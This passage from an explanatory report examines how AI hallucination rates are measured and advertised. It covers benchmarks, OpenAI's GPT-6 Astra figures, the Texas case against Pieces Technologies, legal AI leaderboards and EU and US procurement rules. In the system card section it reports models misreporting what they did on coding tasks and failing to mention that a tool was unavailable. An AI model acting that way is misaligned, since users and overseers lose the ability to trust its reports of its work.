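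All three Claude models held up against confident users but did worse when told to be brief, and GPT-4o mini did the reverse. A result of "no clear effect" does not rule out a small one, because with groups of this size the test would usually miss a change of less than about six points.

Le Jeune and colleagues found that each model's rate changed with the wording, but they did not rank the models separately for each wording, so we don't know how many changed places. Some reversals are likely, because the effects were so uneven. Suppose model A resists 80% of the false premises with neutral instructions and 65% when told to be brief, while model B resists 70% either way. A leads under neutral instructions, and B leads when the instructions ask for brevity. A company building a chatbot that gives short replies would want the second ranking, but a leaderboard that averages the two wordings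 would put A first.

A model can have a high average score and still do worse when the wording changes. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the six models that got worse under both rewordings, but Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark*, the public leaderboard, listed it first in July 2025. There is also reason for caution about that ranking, because Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both judges and tested models, and their majority vote decided most of the hallucination scores. Google DeepMind also helps fund the benchmark.

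Giskard's later results suggest that the problem persists in newer models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) added reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They were better than other models at rejecting false claims that users stated outright, but had no significant advantage when the falsehood was a premise hidden in a leading question. The announcement gives no new figures for tone or brevity, so the evidence on those comes from models now well over a year old.

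### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) reports a longer test of repetition. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then scored the repeated answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. These questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

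Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Some also gave outdated figures as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

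An answer may change between Sunday and Monday because the model picked different words by chance, the company updated the chatbot overnight, or a web search returned different pages. Sometimes the facts have changed, so the answer should change too. Full Fact's test reproduces what users experience, but it can't isolate randomness as Yorke did by running a fixed version of one model three times in a day. Full Fact's definition of consistency also covers reworded questions, so a low score could come from rewording as well as repetition.

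The test is also too small to rank chatbots with close scores. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 22 questions. If one chatbot usually gets three questions wrong and another gets five wrong, the margin of error on the difference is about 23 percentage points, or five questions.

### Getting easy questions right every time

An average over repeated runs or different wordings can hide how reliable a model is. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly however they are worded, and always gets the rest wrong. Model B can answer every question, but only under 60% of the wordings. Both average 60%. B is better for a user who can rephrase and try again, because it will eventually get every question right. If every attempt has to succeed, A is better, because it still gets 60% of the questions right and B gets none. *Revealing what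 benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures the share of equivalent wordings of each question that a model answers correctly, for more than twenty models.

Google DeepMind built a benchmark for cases where every attempt has to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24, 2026, describes 544 easy prompts, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. A model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

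Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but passed only 80.5% to 92.4% of the families (85.8% on average). Much of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time.

Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic score between 98.5% and 100% when one success in several attempts is enough, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when every attempt has to succeed. On the stricter measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and GPT-6.2 Sol second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). With 136 families, the margin of error on the difference between two models near the top is roughly eight points, or less if they tend to fail the same families. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore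 clearly ahead of the fifth-placed model, but its lead over the second could be due to chance.

The family score combines the effects of repetition and rewording. A model that always gets three variants right and always fails the fourth answers consistently, but it fails the family just like a model that gets one variant wrong by chance. Kelly and colleagues also use a score for repeated attempts at a single prompt, which is the better measure of repetition alone. Rojas describes the 7.6% of families that GPT-6.2 Astra failed as about one in thirteen easy questions. That overstates the problem, since a model can fail a family by getting a single variant wrong.

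The researchers' choice of prompts also makes the models look less reliable than they would on easy questions in general. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of these models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this mix could have given OpenAI a small advantage, because more of the prompts would be ones its competitors' models find hard.

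Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their position, made up 73% of the wrong answers, and these are not the kind of hallucination that the other benchmarks measure. Someone choosing a model for text would learn more from the ranking on the 57 text-only families, where the margin of error on the gap between two leading models would be about 12 points.

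## Claims made to customers: GPT-6 Astra, Pieces Technologies and legal research tools

Companies also quote hallucination rates to customers, usually from tests they ran themselves. To use such a figure, a customer needs to know what the model had to do, what total the company divided by, and who or what judged the answers. OpenAI published almost none of this for the hallucination rate it gave at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, advertised a tiny rate to hospitals, and the state's attorney general objected. Two outside testers of legal research tools have published enough detail to show that much of a difference between their rankings comes from one scoring rule.

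### What OpenAI's 4.2% measures

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports rates on an "Internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table cells for Anthropic's and Google's models are empty. The announcement doesn't describe the prompts or the judge, give the total used to calculate the rates, or say whether the models could search the web.

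The benchmark probably measures false claims about the model's own abilities rather than factual errors. OpenAI lists it under "Alignment", next to tests of whether a model stays within its authorized limits. In the accompanying text, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination" evaluation and reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities and "affordances", meaning the tools and actions available to it. That is close to the ratio of the benchmark's two scores (12.2 / 4.2 = 2.9). OpenAI does not confirm that the benchmark and the evaluation are the same test, but if they are, 4.2% is a rate of false claims about what Astra can do, such as offering to book a meeting when it has no access to a calendar.

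Such a test is useful to people who hand tasks to an agent, but readers could interpret its label differently. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate" fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, and many readers would take the lower figure to mean that about one answer in 24 contains a false statement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate test of factual accuracy, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than Sol on both measures, with a larger improvement at low reasoning settings than at high ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

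Choosing conversations where earlier models failed can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two equally good models each make an error in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, but both fail in only 40 of them. On a test built from the first model's 100 failures, the second model would fail 40%. If the first model repeated 80 of its errors when asked again, it would appear to fail twice as often as the second. This could inflate Astra's advantage if many of the flagged conversations came from Sol or from models with similar weaknesses.

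The system card also includes two tests of whether a model misleads the user about its work. At maximum effort, Sol misreported what it had done on coding tasks four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Neither ratio matches the 2.9 in the announcement, so that figure probably comes from a different test.

The 4.2% is also hard to interpret because OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting, which for a hallucination rate presumably means the lowest. Picking the lowest of several results makes a model look slightly better than it is. If a model had a true rate of 5% at each of five settings, and OpenAI tested each setting on 500 separate items, the lowest of the five results would average about 3.9%.

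### A rate that changed twice

In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed some of its figures, including the hallucination rate.

| Copy of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
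| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2.0% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Variation of a few points can be as large as a rate of 4.2%, though it hardly matters for a score of 90%.

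The difference between Astra's two figures, 4.2% and 2.0%, would be within the margin of error if they came from separate runs with fewer than about 475 test items each. Astra's lead over Sol would be clear with only about 90 items. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark and doesn't give the number of items.

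Both pairs of figures rank the two models in the same order, so a customer deciding whether to upgrade from Sol would have reached the same decision with either pair. But the advertised improvement would have changed from "three times less likely" to nearly five times.

The changes didn't all favour OpenAI, as two of Anthropic's models also gained on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift just before a launch because the model's settings and the grading are still changing. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

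OpenAI has explained changes to other results. The system card's change log gives the date of a correction to Astra's health scores and the reason for it, a misconfigured test. A later Filipino edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a footnote explaining a changed cybersecurity score, but none about the hallucination benchmark.

### Outside figures for the same model

GPT-6 Astra also has hallucination rates on three benchmarks that OpenAI doesn't run.

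| Test | Rate | Total | Most useful to someone who |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal benchmark | 4.2% | Not published | Probably: relies on Astra to say what it can do |
| Vectara's new articles | 8.7% | Summaries | Wants a document summarized |
| HalluHard with web search | 27.2% | Cited claims, or whole replies for coding | Wants a long answer with sources |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 49.8% | Questions not answered correctly | Asks for facts without search |

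The rates could all be correct, even though the highest is almost twelve times the lowest. For example, if Astra answered 60% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, a rate of 49.8% would mean it answered about 20% of all questions incorrectly.

Comparisons with older models also depend on the test. On HalluHard with search, Astra's rate is well below GPT-5.2's 38.2% and slightly below Claude Opus 4.5's 30.2%. On Vectara's articles, Astra does better than GPT-5.2 (10.8%) but worse than GPT-4.1 (5.6%), a much older OpenAI model. A company that uses GPT-4.1 only for summaries would therefore have no reason to switch to Astra for its hallucination rate, regardless of the improvement on OpenAI's internal benchmark.

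Customers can't use the 4.2% rate to choose between Astra and a competitor's model, because OpenAI gives no competitor's rate on the same test. If another company reports 8% or 10% on a different benchmark, the gap could come from the benchmarks rather than the models.

### One severe hallucination per 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General's Office said at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time.

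Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces Technologies advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below 1 per 100,000. These two limits are equal. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a law firm's account, quotes a definition of hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", along with the company's promise that its software drafts clinical notes so that doctors and nurses "don't have to".

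The attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. He concluded the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' safety. The state announced a settlement on September 18, 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

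Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. According to Healthcare Dive, the company said in a release that it had signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", not a financial settlement. Legal Newsline reported that the company disputed the attorney general's press release about the agreement.

According to Holland & Knight (2024), the agreement requires clear and conspicuous disclosures about such metrics. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* adds that Pieces paid nothing but accepted stricter requirements for its future marketing, and that Texas needed no new AI law to bring the case.

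The settlement doesn't establish the software's true hallucination rate, because "likely inaccurate" is a legal allegation and a company can settle without conceding it. Even if the advertised figure was correct, hospitals would have needed much more information to use it.

The quoted rate has no unit, so it could mean one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries or per 100,000 statements. If a summary contains 20 statements, the second rate equals one per 5,000 summaries. A hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day would then see a severe hallucination about every five days, instead of every 100 days.

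A rate that counts only "severe" hallucinations can also leave out a large number of errors. If one summary in 1,000 contained a hallucination and the company classed one in 100 of those as severe, the severe rate would be one in 100,000 summaries. Hospitals would need to know who decided what counts as severe and whether it includes, for example, a wrong drug dose that a nurse noticed in time.

### What it would take to support the claim

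To show with 95% confidence that the rate of severe hallucinations is below one in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries would be about e^(−n/100,000), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. At five minutes per summary, the review would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer.

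A language-model judge could read that many summaries, but its false alarms would far outnumber its correct flags. Even if it wrongly flagged only one sound summary in 1,000, a much lower rate than the detectors and judges had in the earlier studies, it would raise about 100 false alarms among 100,000 summaries. It would raise at most one correct flag, so the measured rate would be about 100 times the advertised one.

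Doctors could read the 100 or so flagged summaries and dismiss the false alarms, but they would still not know how many severe hallucinations the judge had missed. They could estimate this by inserting known errors into real summaries and counting how many the judge caught, although artificial errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Disproving the claim would have been much easier. If the true rate were one severe hallucination per 1,000 summaries, a hospital that checked 3,000 summaries against the patients' records would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If Pieces' figure were correct, the chance would be 3%. The hospitals had the records and the summaries, so they could have run this check without the company's help. Clinicians would have needed about 250 hours and an agreed definition of "severe".

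### A promise of no hallucinations

Some makers of legal research software have promised customers that their tools never hallucinate. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of leading legal research tools, takes its title from that promise. A single hallucination would disprove it. If a tool hallucinated on 5% of a firm's questions, the firm would have a 95% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer in 60 questions. At a rate of 1%, it would need about 300 questions for the same chance.

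The promise also depends on what counts as a hallucination. A tool can cite only real cases and still misstate what they decided. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5.2 with web search cited sources that didn't support its claims about seven times as often as it gave a faulty reference. A vendor that counted only invented references would report the much lower rate. In a lawyer's brief, a real case that doesn't support the argument can be as harmful as an invented one, and harder to notice because the citation leads to a real judgment.

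A law firm could therefore write questions based on its past work, where its lawyers already know the answers, and count the two kinds of error separately. That would test the vendor's promise on the kind of work the firm does, but 60 questions would not be enough to rank two tools with similar error rates.

### The same legal work, scored with and without a hallucination check

Newer tests of legal AI cover more than research questions. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), who work at Harvey, describe tasks that consist of an instruction, a client's documents and a piece of work to produce. In one public example, the task is to write a report on which of a company's contracts have clauses that apply if the company's ownership changes.

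Harvey grades the work against a list of criteria, and a model passes a task only if it meets every one. This makes pass rates low and very sensitive to the judge. In a run by the testing firm Vals AI, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks, which is the rate to expect if each task had about 35 independent criteria. Under that assumption, a slightly stricter judge that found 95.3% of the criteria met would lower the pass rate to about 19%. This is only a rough estimate, because failures tend to cluster in the same tasks.

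Two firms have run 120 private tasks from Harvey's benchmark and published different rankings. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses Harvey's own grading method, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, and also checks every piece of work against the client's documents. Under this check, work with a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, gets no credit even if it meets all the criteria. Minor errors unlikely to affect the legal interpretation don't lower the score. Artificial Analysis added the check because Harvey had found that hallucinations were a main factor in lawyers' preferences for one piece of work over another.

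Nine models appear under matching names in both Vals AI's results and the top 15 entries on LAB-AA. For models with several LAB-AA entries, the table uses the highest-scoring one. It also gives a rough estimate of what each model would have scored on LAB-AA without the hallucination check.

| Model | LAB-AA score | Material hallucinations per task | Estimated score without the check | Vals AI score |
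|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 0.06 | 16% | 16.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 0.62 | 24% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 11.1% | 0.05 | 12% | 12.1% |
| Muse Wonder | 10.0% | 0.89 | 24% | 23.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | 0.74 | 20% | 18.3% |
| Qwen4 Max | 9.4% | 0.36 | 13% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 0.03 | 9% | 7.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 0.75 | 15% | 5.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.9% | 0.09 | 8% | 6.3% |

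The estimate assumes that hallucinations are distributed randomly across tasks. If the average is *m* per task, a share e^(−m) of tasks has none. For Muse Wonder Full, a Meta model, *m* is 0.62, so the share is 54%. Dividing its 13.1% by 0.54 gives about 24%.

For seven of the nine models, this estimate is within two points of the Vals AI score, which is strong evidence that the hallucination check accounts for much of the difference between the two boards. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first of the nine when the check is applied but fifth on Vals AI's board, behind four models that made at least six times as many material hallucinations.

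The two leaderboards rank nine of the 36 model pairs in opposite orders, and one pair is tied on LAB-AA, so Kendall's τ is about 0.47. Seven of the nine reversals put GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol ahead of a model with far more hallucinations, as one would expect from the check.

The check can't explain all of the differences between the two boards. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on LAB-AA than on Vals AI's board despite making 0.75 material hallucinations per task. The model may have run with different settings, since it cost $39.84 per task in one test and $19.37 in the other. The judges and the software that runs the models also differ, and Vals AI warns that its results are not comparable with those on LAB-AA. The assumption that hallucinations are spread randomly across tasks also fails for at least one model. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 8.9% with 1.68 material hallucinations per task, so the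 same calculation would put its score without the check at an implausible 48%. Its hallucinations must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

The gaps near the top are also uncertain. Astra for Law 6.2, a legal version of OpenAI's model, leads LAB-AA with 20.8%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.0%. With 120 tasks, the margin of error on that 5.8-point difference is about ten points, or seven if the two models' results on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5.

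A low number of hallucinations alone would be a poor guide for a law firm. GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort made only 0.03 hallucinations per task but scored 8.1%, because much of its work missed at least one criterion. Among the 15 leading entries, Muse Spark 1.3 met the highest share of the criteria, 96.0%, but also made the most hallucinations. A firm whose lawyers check every statement against the documents might prefer a more complete draft with more errors, while one that wants to use the work with little editing would care more about the combined score.

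An earlier version of LAB-AA shows how much a ranking can depend on which version of a benchmark is used. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 14.2%, almost double the next best score. That version used one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had no hallucination check. In the November results, the later Fable 5.2 scores 7.2%. Artificial Analysis changed the tasks, judges and scoring between the two versions, so the lower score doesn't mean that Anthropic's newer model is worse at legal work.

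### Which claims could a buyer check?

The published information differs widely between these cases.

| Claim or test | Task | Total | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 4.2% | "Internal hallucination benchmark" | Not given | Not given |
| Pieces' rate below 1 per 100,000 | Clinical summaries and notes | No unit in the quoted claim | None in the quoted claim |
| A legal tool with no hallucinations | Legal research | All answers | Not needed if lawyers check the sources |
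| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Legal work from a client's documents | 120 tasks | Three named models |
| HLAB-Vals-1.1 | Legal work from a client's documents | 120 tasks | Two named models |

OpenAI's 4.2% figure is the hardest to check. A customer can test whether Astra makes false claims about its own abilities, for example by disconnecting a tool and asking Astra to do a task that requires it. But a result of 10% would not contradict OpenAI's figure, because the customer's prompts might be harder than OpenAI's.

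Hospitals and law firms could test the claims made to them more easily, even though the vendors gave less technical detail, because hospitals had the records and law firms could look up the cases. Their main difficulty would be agreeing with the vendor on what counts as a hallucination. A hospital could write that definition into the contract before the trial, along with how many summaries to check and who will check them.

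Outsiders can't rerun the legal benchmarks' private tasks, but Harvey has also published some. A law firm could run two models on the public tasks and have its own lawyers look for material hallucinations. This would show whether the automatic check misses more errors from one model than from the other, which the published results don't show. Developers may have trained the models on the public tasks, so the firm should add some from its own closed cases.

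Praise from an expert user can't replace such a test. In OpenAI's announcement, Niko Grupen of Harvey, one of the benchmark's creators, calls GPT-6 Astra a significant improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks and praises it for pointing out unsupported assumptions. Its low number of hallucinations on LAB-AA is consistent with that praise. But it passed only 8.6% of the tasks there and 7.1% in Vals AI's run, so a firm that relied on the endorsement alone could badly underestimate how much work its lawyers would have to finish.

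## Purchasing rules and laws that ask for accuracy figures

Suppose an insurer's tender for a language model requires a hallucination rate under 10%. Four vendors bid, and the insurer looks up their models on Vectara's leaderboard as of October 2026 and on AA-Omniscience v1.1.

| Model | Vectara, new articles | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% (pass) | 60.8% (fail) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.7% (pass) | 49.8% (fail) |
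| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.9% (pass) | 50.3% (fail) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 12.1% (fail) | 4.3% (pass) |

Every model passes on one leaderboard and fails on the other, since one tests summaries of a supplied text and the other tests whether a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Of the six pairs of models, the two leaderboards put only Astra and Opus in the same order, which gives a Kendall's τ of −0.67. If the tender doesn't name the test, each vendor can quote its better figure and all four will meet the requirement.

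The same 10% limit is also strict on Artificial Analysis's board but loose on Vectara's. Artificial Analysis lists Argon's 4% as the lowest rate and 11% as the second lowest, so a model at 10% would come second. On Vectara's new articles, GPT-4.1 had a rate of 5.6% a year earlier.

### Writing a limit that can be tested

Even if a tender names the leaderboard, whether a model passes can depend on how it is run and scored. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon fails at high reasoning effort (11.4%) but passes at medium effort (4.2%). It also passes at high effort if the tender counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. The insurer therefore has to specify the test, the effort setting, the total that wrong answers are divided by, and a minimum share of questions answered.

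Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate was 9.9% on about 7,700 articles, with a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points, so the result can't establish that its rate on similar articles is below 10%. Opus could also lose the contract because of a small change in the detector. If a new version wrongly flagged two more of every 1,000 sound summaries, the same model's measured rate would be just over 10%.

The insurer could avoid relying on either board by testing the bidders on 1,000 of its own claim files and having its staff check the summaries. If it accepted any model with fewer than 100 hallucinated summaries, a model with a true hallucination rate of 11% would pass about 14% of the time. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 10%, which means no more than 82 hallucinated summaries, but a model with a true rate of 8% would then fail almost 40% of the time. With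 4,000 files, the limit would rise to 364 and the same model would almost never fail, but the staff would have four times as much to read.

A private buyer can write all of this into its own tender, but legislators and government purchasing offices must write rules for thousands of products at once. So far, they have mostly not specified which test to use.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 15 covers *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes tools for selecting job applicants and AI used as a safety component in certain products. A general chatbot isn't in this category merely because it hallucinates. But a company that builds a tool on GPT-6 Astra to rank job applicants and summarize their applications is the *provider* of a high-risk system and must meet the article's requirements. The employer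 that uses the tool is the *deployer*.

Article 15 sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems but doesn't mention hallucination. Its first paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under the second, the Commission must work with measurement and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The third requires the instructions for use to state the system's levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics".

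None of these paragraphs sets a minimum or names a metric, so in practice the provider chooses the metric. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the requirements for high-risk systems as deliberately open-ended, with the provider responsible for judging the risk and choosing suitable measures.

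The Commission has warned against reading "accuracy" too literally. Davenport (2025), in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, quotes its definition of accuracy as the capability of a system to perform the task for which it was designed. Statistical accuracy is only one possible way to measure that. Davenport, who leads the European working group on these standards but was giving personal views, illustrates the difference with a cancer that affects 1% of people. A test that always reports "no cancer" is wrong 1% of the time. A test that finds every cancer but also wrongly flags 2% of healthy people is wrong 1.98% of the time. The first test is more accurate but useless, as is a model that avoids hallucinating by never answering.

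ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, had raised this objection in early 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, warning that a system for diagnosing cancer could have high accuracy and still miss a dangerous number of cases. The Commission's definition addresses that objection but makes comparison harder, because each provider must first work out what performing its task means before measuring it.

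### Two providers, both at 97%

Two providers could therefore both comply while declaring figures that aren't comparable. Suppose both sell tools that summarize job applications. Provider A declares that 97% of its summaries contain no unsupported statements. Provider B declares that the application supports 97% of the statements in its summaries. If each summary contains ten statements and errors are independent, only 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of B's summaries contain no unsupported statements. B's tool would then produce a faulty summary almost nine times as often as A's, but an employer comparing the two figures would think the tools equally good.

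The declaration still has some value, because an employer that reads the metric as well as the number can see that A counted summaries and B counted statements. It can then ask B for the missing figure or do the count itself. Customers had no such way to check OpenAI's 4.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra.

Article 13, which Davenport also quotes, goes further than Article 15 by requiring the instructions to state the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. If a tool hallucinates much more on long documents, or at one reasoning setting, it seems the provider would have to disclose that. This could be more useful to an employer than the headline rate, because it shows when that rate stops applying. It is still unclear how much detail will satisfy a regulator.

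The Act also regulates whole systems, while the benchmarks in earlier sections mostly rank models. A provider may add a search tool, its own prompt and a filter that removes unsupported sentences, and each of these changes the hallucination rate. A provider that copied the underlying model's leaderboard rate into the instructions would be reporting the rate for a different product.

Providers may struggle to show that they meet the requirement of consistent performance if the judge changes. A provider that declares a figure in 2027 may find in 2029 that the original judge is no longer available, as happened to Artificial Analysis. Unless the provider has kept old answers for the new judge to rescore, it won't be able to tell a change in the system from a change in the judge.

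### What the standards will and won't fix

The Act leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which the European Commission requests from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Providers may also show compliance in other ways. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex to each standard will map the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses.

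The European Commission requested detailed technical specifications of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. For language systems, the relevant document is ISO/IEC 23282, a draft international standard that European bodies are preparing to adopt. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, held its public enquiry on the draft from September 4 to November 4, 2026.

The draft offers a large choice of methods. DIN's table of contents lists automatic metrics, human evaluation protocols, and quality and error criteria. It has sections on question answering, summarization and systems with several components, but no heading on hallucination. A provider might count hallucinations under the error criteria, or it might use a word-overlap metric that the draft lists for generated text, such as ROUGE-1, which counts the words a text shares with a reference.

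That choice could hide the errors that matter most. If the reference sentence is "Revenue fell 3 percent in the second quarter", a false summary that changes "fell" to "rose" gets a legitimate ROUGE score of 88%, because it shares seven of the eight words. A correct summary that reads "Sales dropped 3 percent between April and June" scores only 25%, because it shares two words.

The draft is stricter about how to report a metric once a provider has chosen it. StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI* describes guidance on selecting evaluation methods and requirements on implementing the metrics. Davenport's extracts from the 2025 text show what such requirements look like for BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with human translations. Evaluators must specify:

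- how many reference translations they used
- whether capital letters count
- how they split the text into units
- whether they ignored punctuation
- the longest word sequence they compared
- how they averaged the scores

A matching list for hallucination rates would cover the judge and its version, the judge's instructions, the denominator, the treatment of abstentions and the reasoning effort. It would require the two providers at 97% to state what they counted, though they could still count different things.

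Even with every item specified, the same score can reflect different quality in different languages. According to the 2025 text, typical BLEU scores for news in well-resourced languages are 30 to 45, and languages with many word endings usually score lower for the same perceived quality. A buyer couldn't tell from the scores alone whether a Finnish system was better than a Spanish one.

Davenport considers the test material the harder problem. Language identification has well-established metrics, but nobody in the working group knew how to specify the samples. Five words are enough to tell English from French but far too few to tell American from British English, so a rule with one sample length would make some providers' tests trivial and others' nearly impossible. A standard for hallucination rates would face the same problem, because the rate per summary depends heavily on which documents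 the models summarize.

### Later dates for late standards

These standards are behind schedule. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's list for July 2026, shows the accuracy standards for language and computer vision as still in development. The quality management standard received formal approval in June, but CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) entry still marked it as not harmonised under the Act.

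To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided in October 2025 to skip the formal vote on those that received a positive response at the enquiry stage, and to hold any comments for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. If they did this with the accuracy standard, the first edition could be published without a required hallucination metric even if a national body had asked for one. Critics have faulted the process for secrecy as well as delay. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in late November to make the drafting of these standards more transparent.

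In response to the delay, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Most of the Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but these requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by EU product safety laws. The regulation cites the late standards as one reason for the burden on companies.

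If a provider puts a recruitment tool on the market before December 2, 2027, the requirements will apply only if the provider significantly changes the tool's design afterwards. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. For several years, then, an employer may be comparing a new tool with a declared accuracy level and an older one that has none.

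The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. The Commission could use them to recommend a metric for particular uses, which would be quicker than waiting for a standard.

### US federal purchases

US Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, *truth-seeking*, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, *ideological neutrality*, forbids models that manipulate answers in favour of an ideology.

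In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to explain how agencies should apply the principles. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. At a minimum, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad answers, and a model, system or data card, which describes how the product works and its limits. Agencies can ask for more, including evaluation results. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published a draft clause that would write the principles into its contracts.

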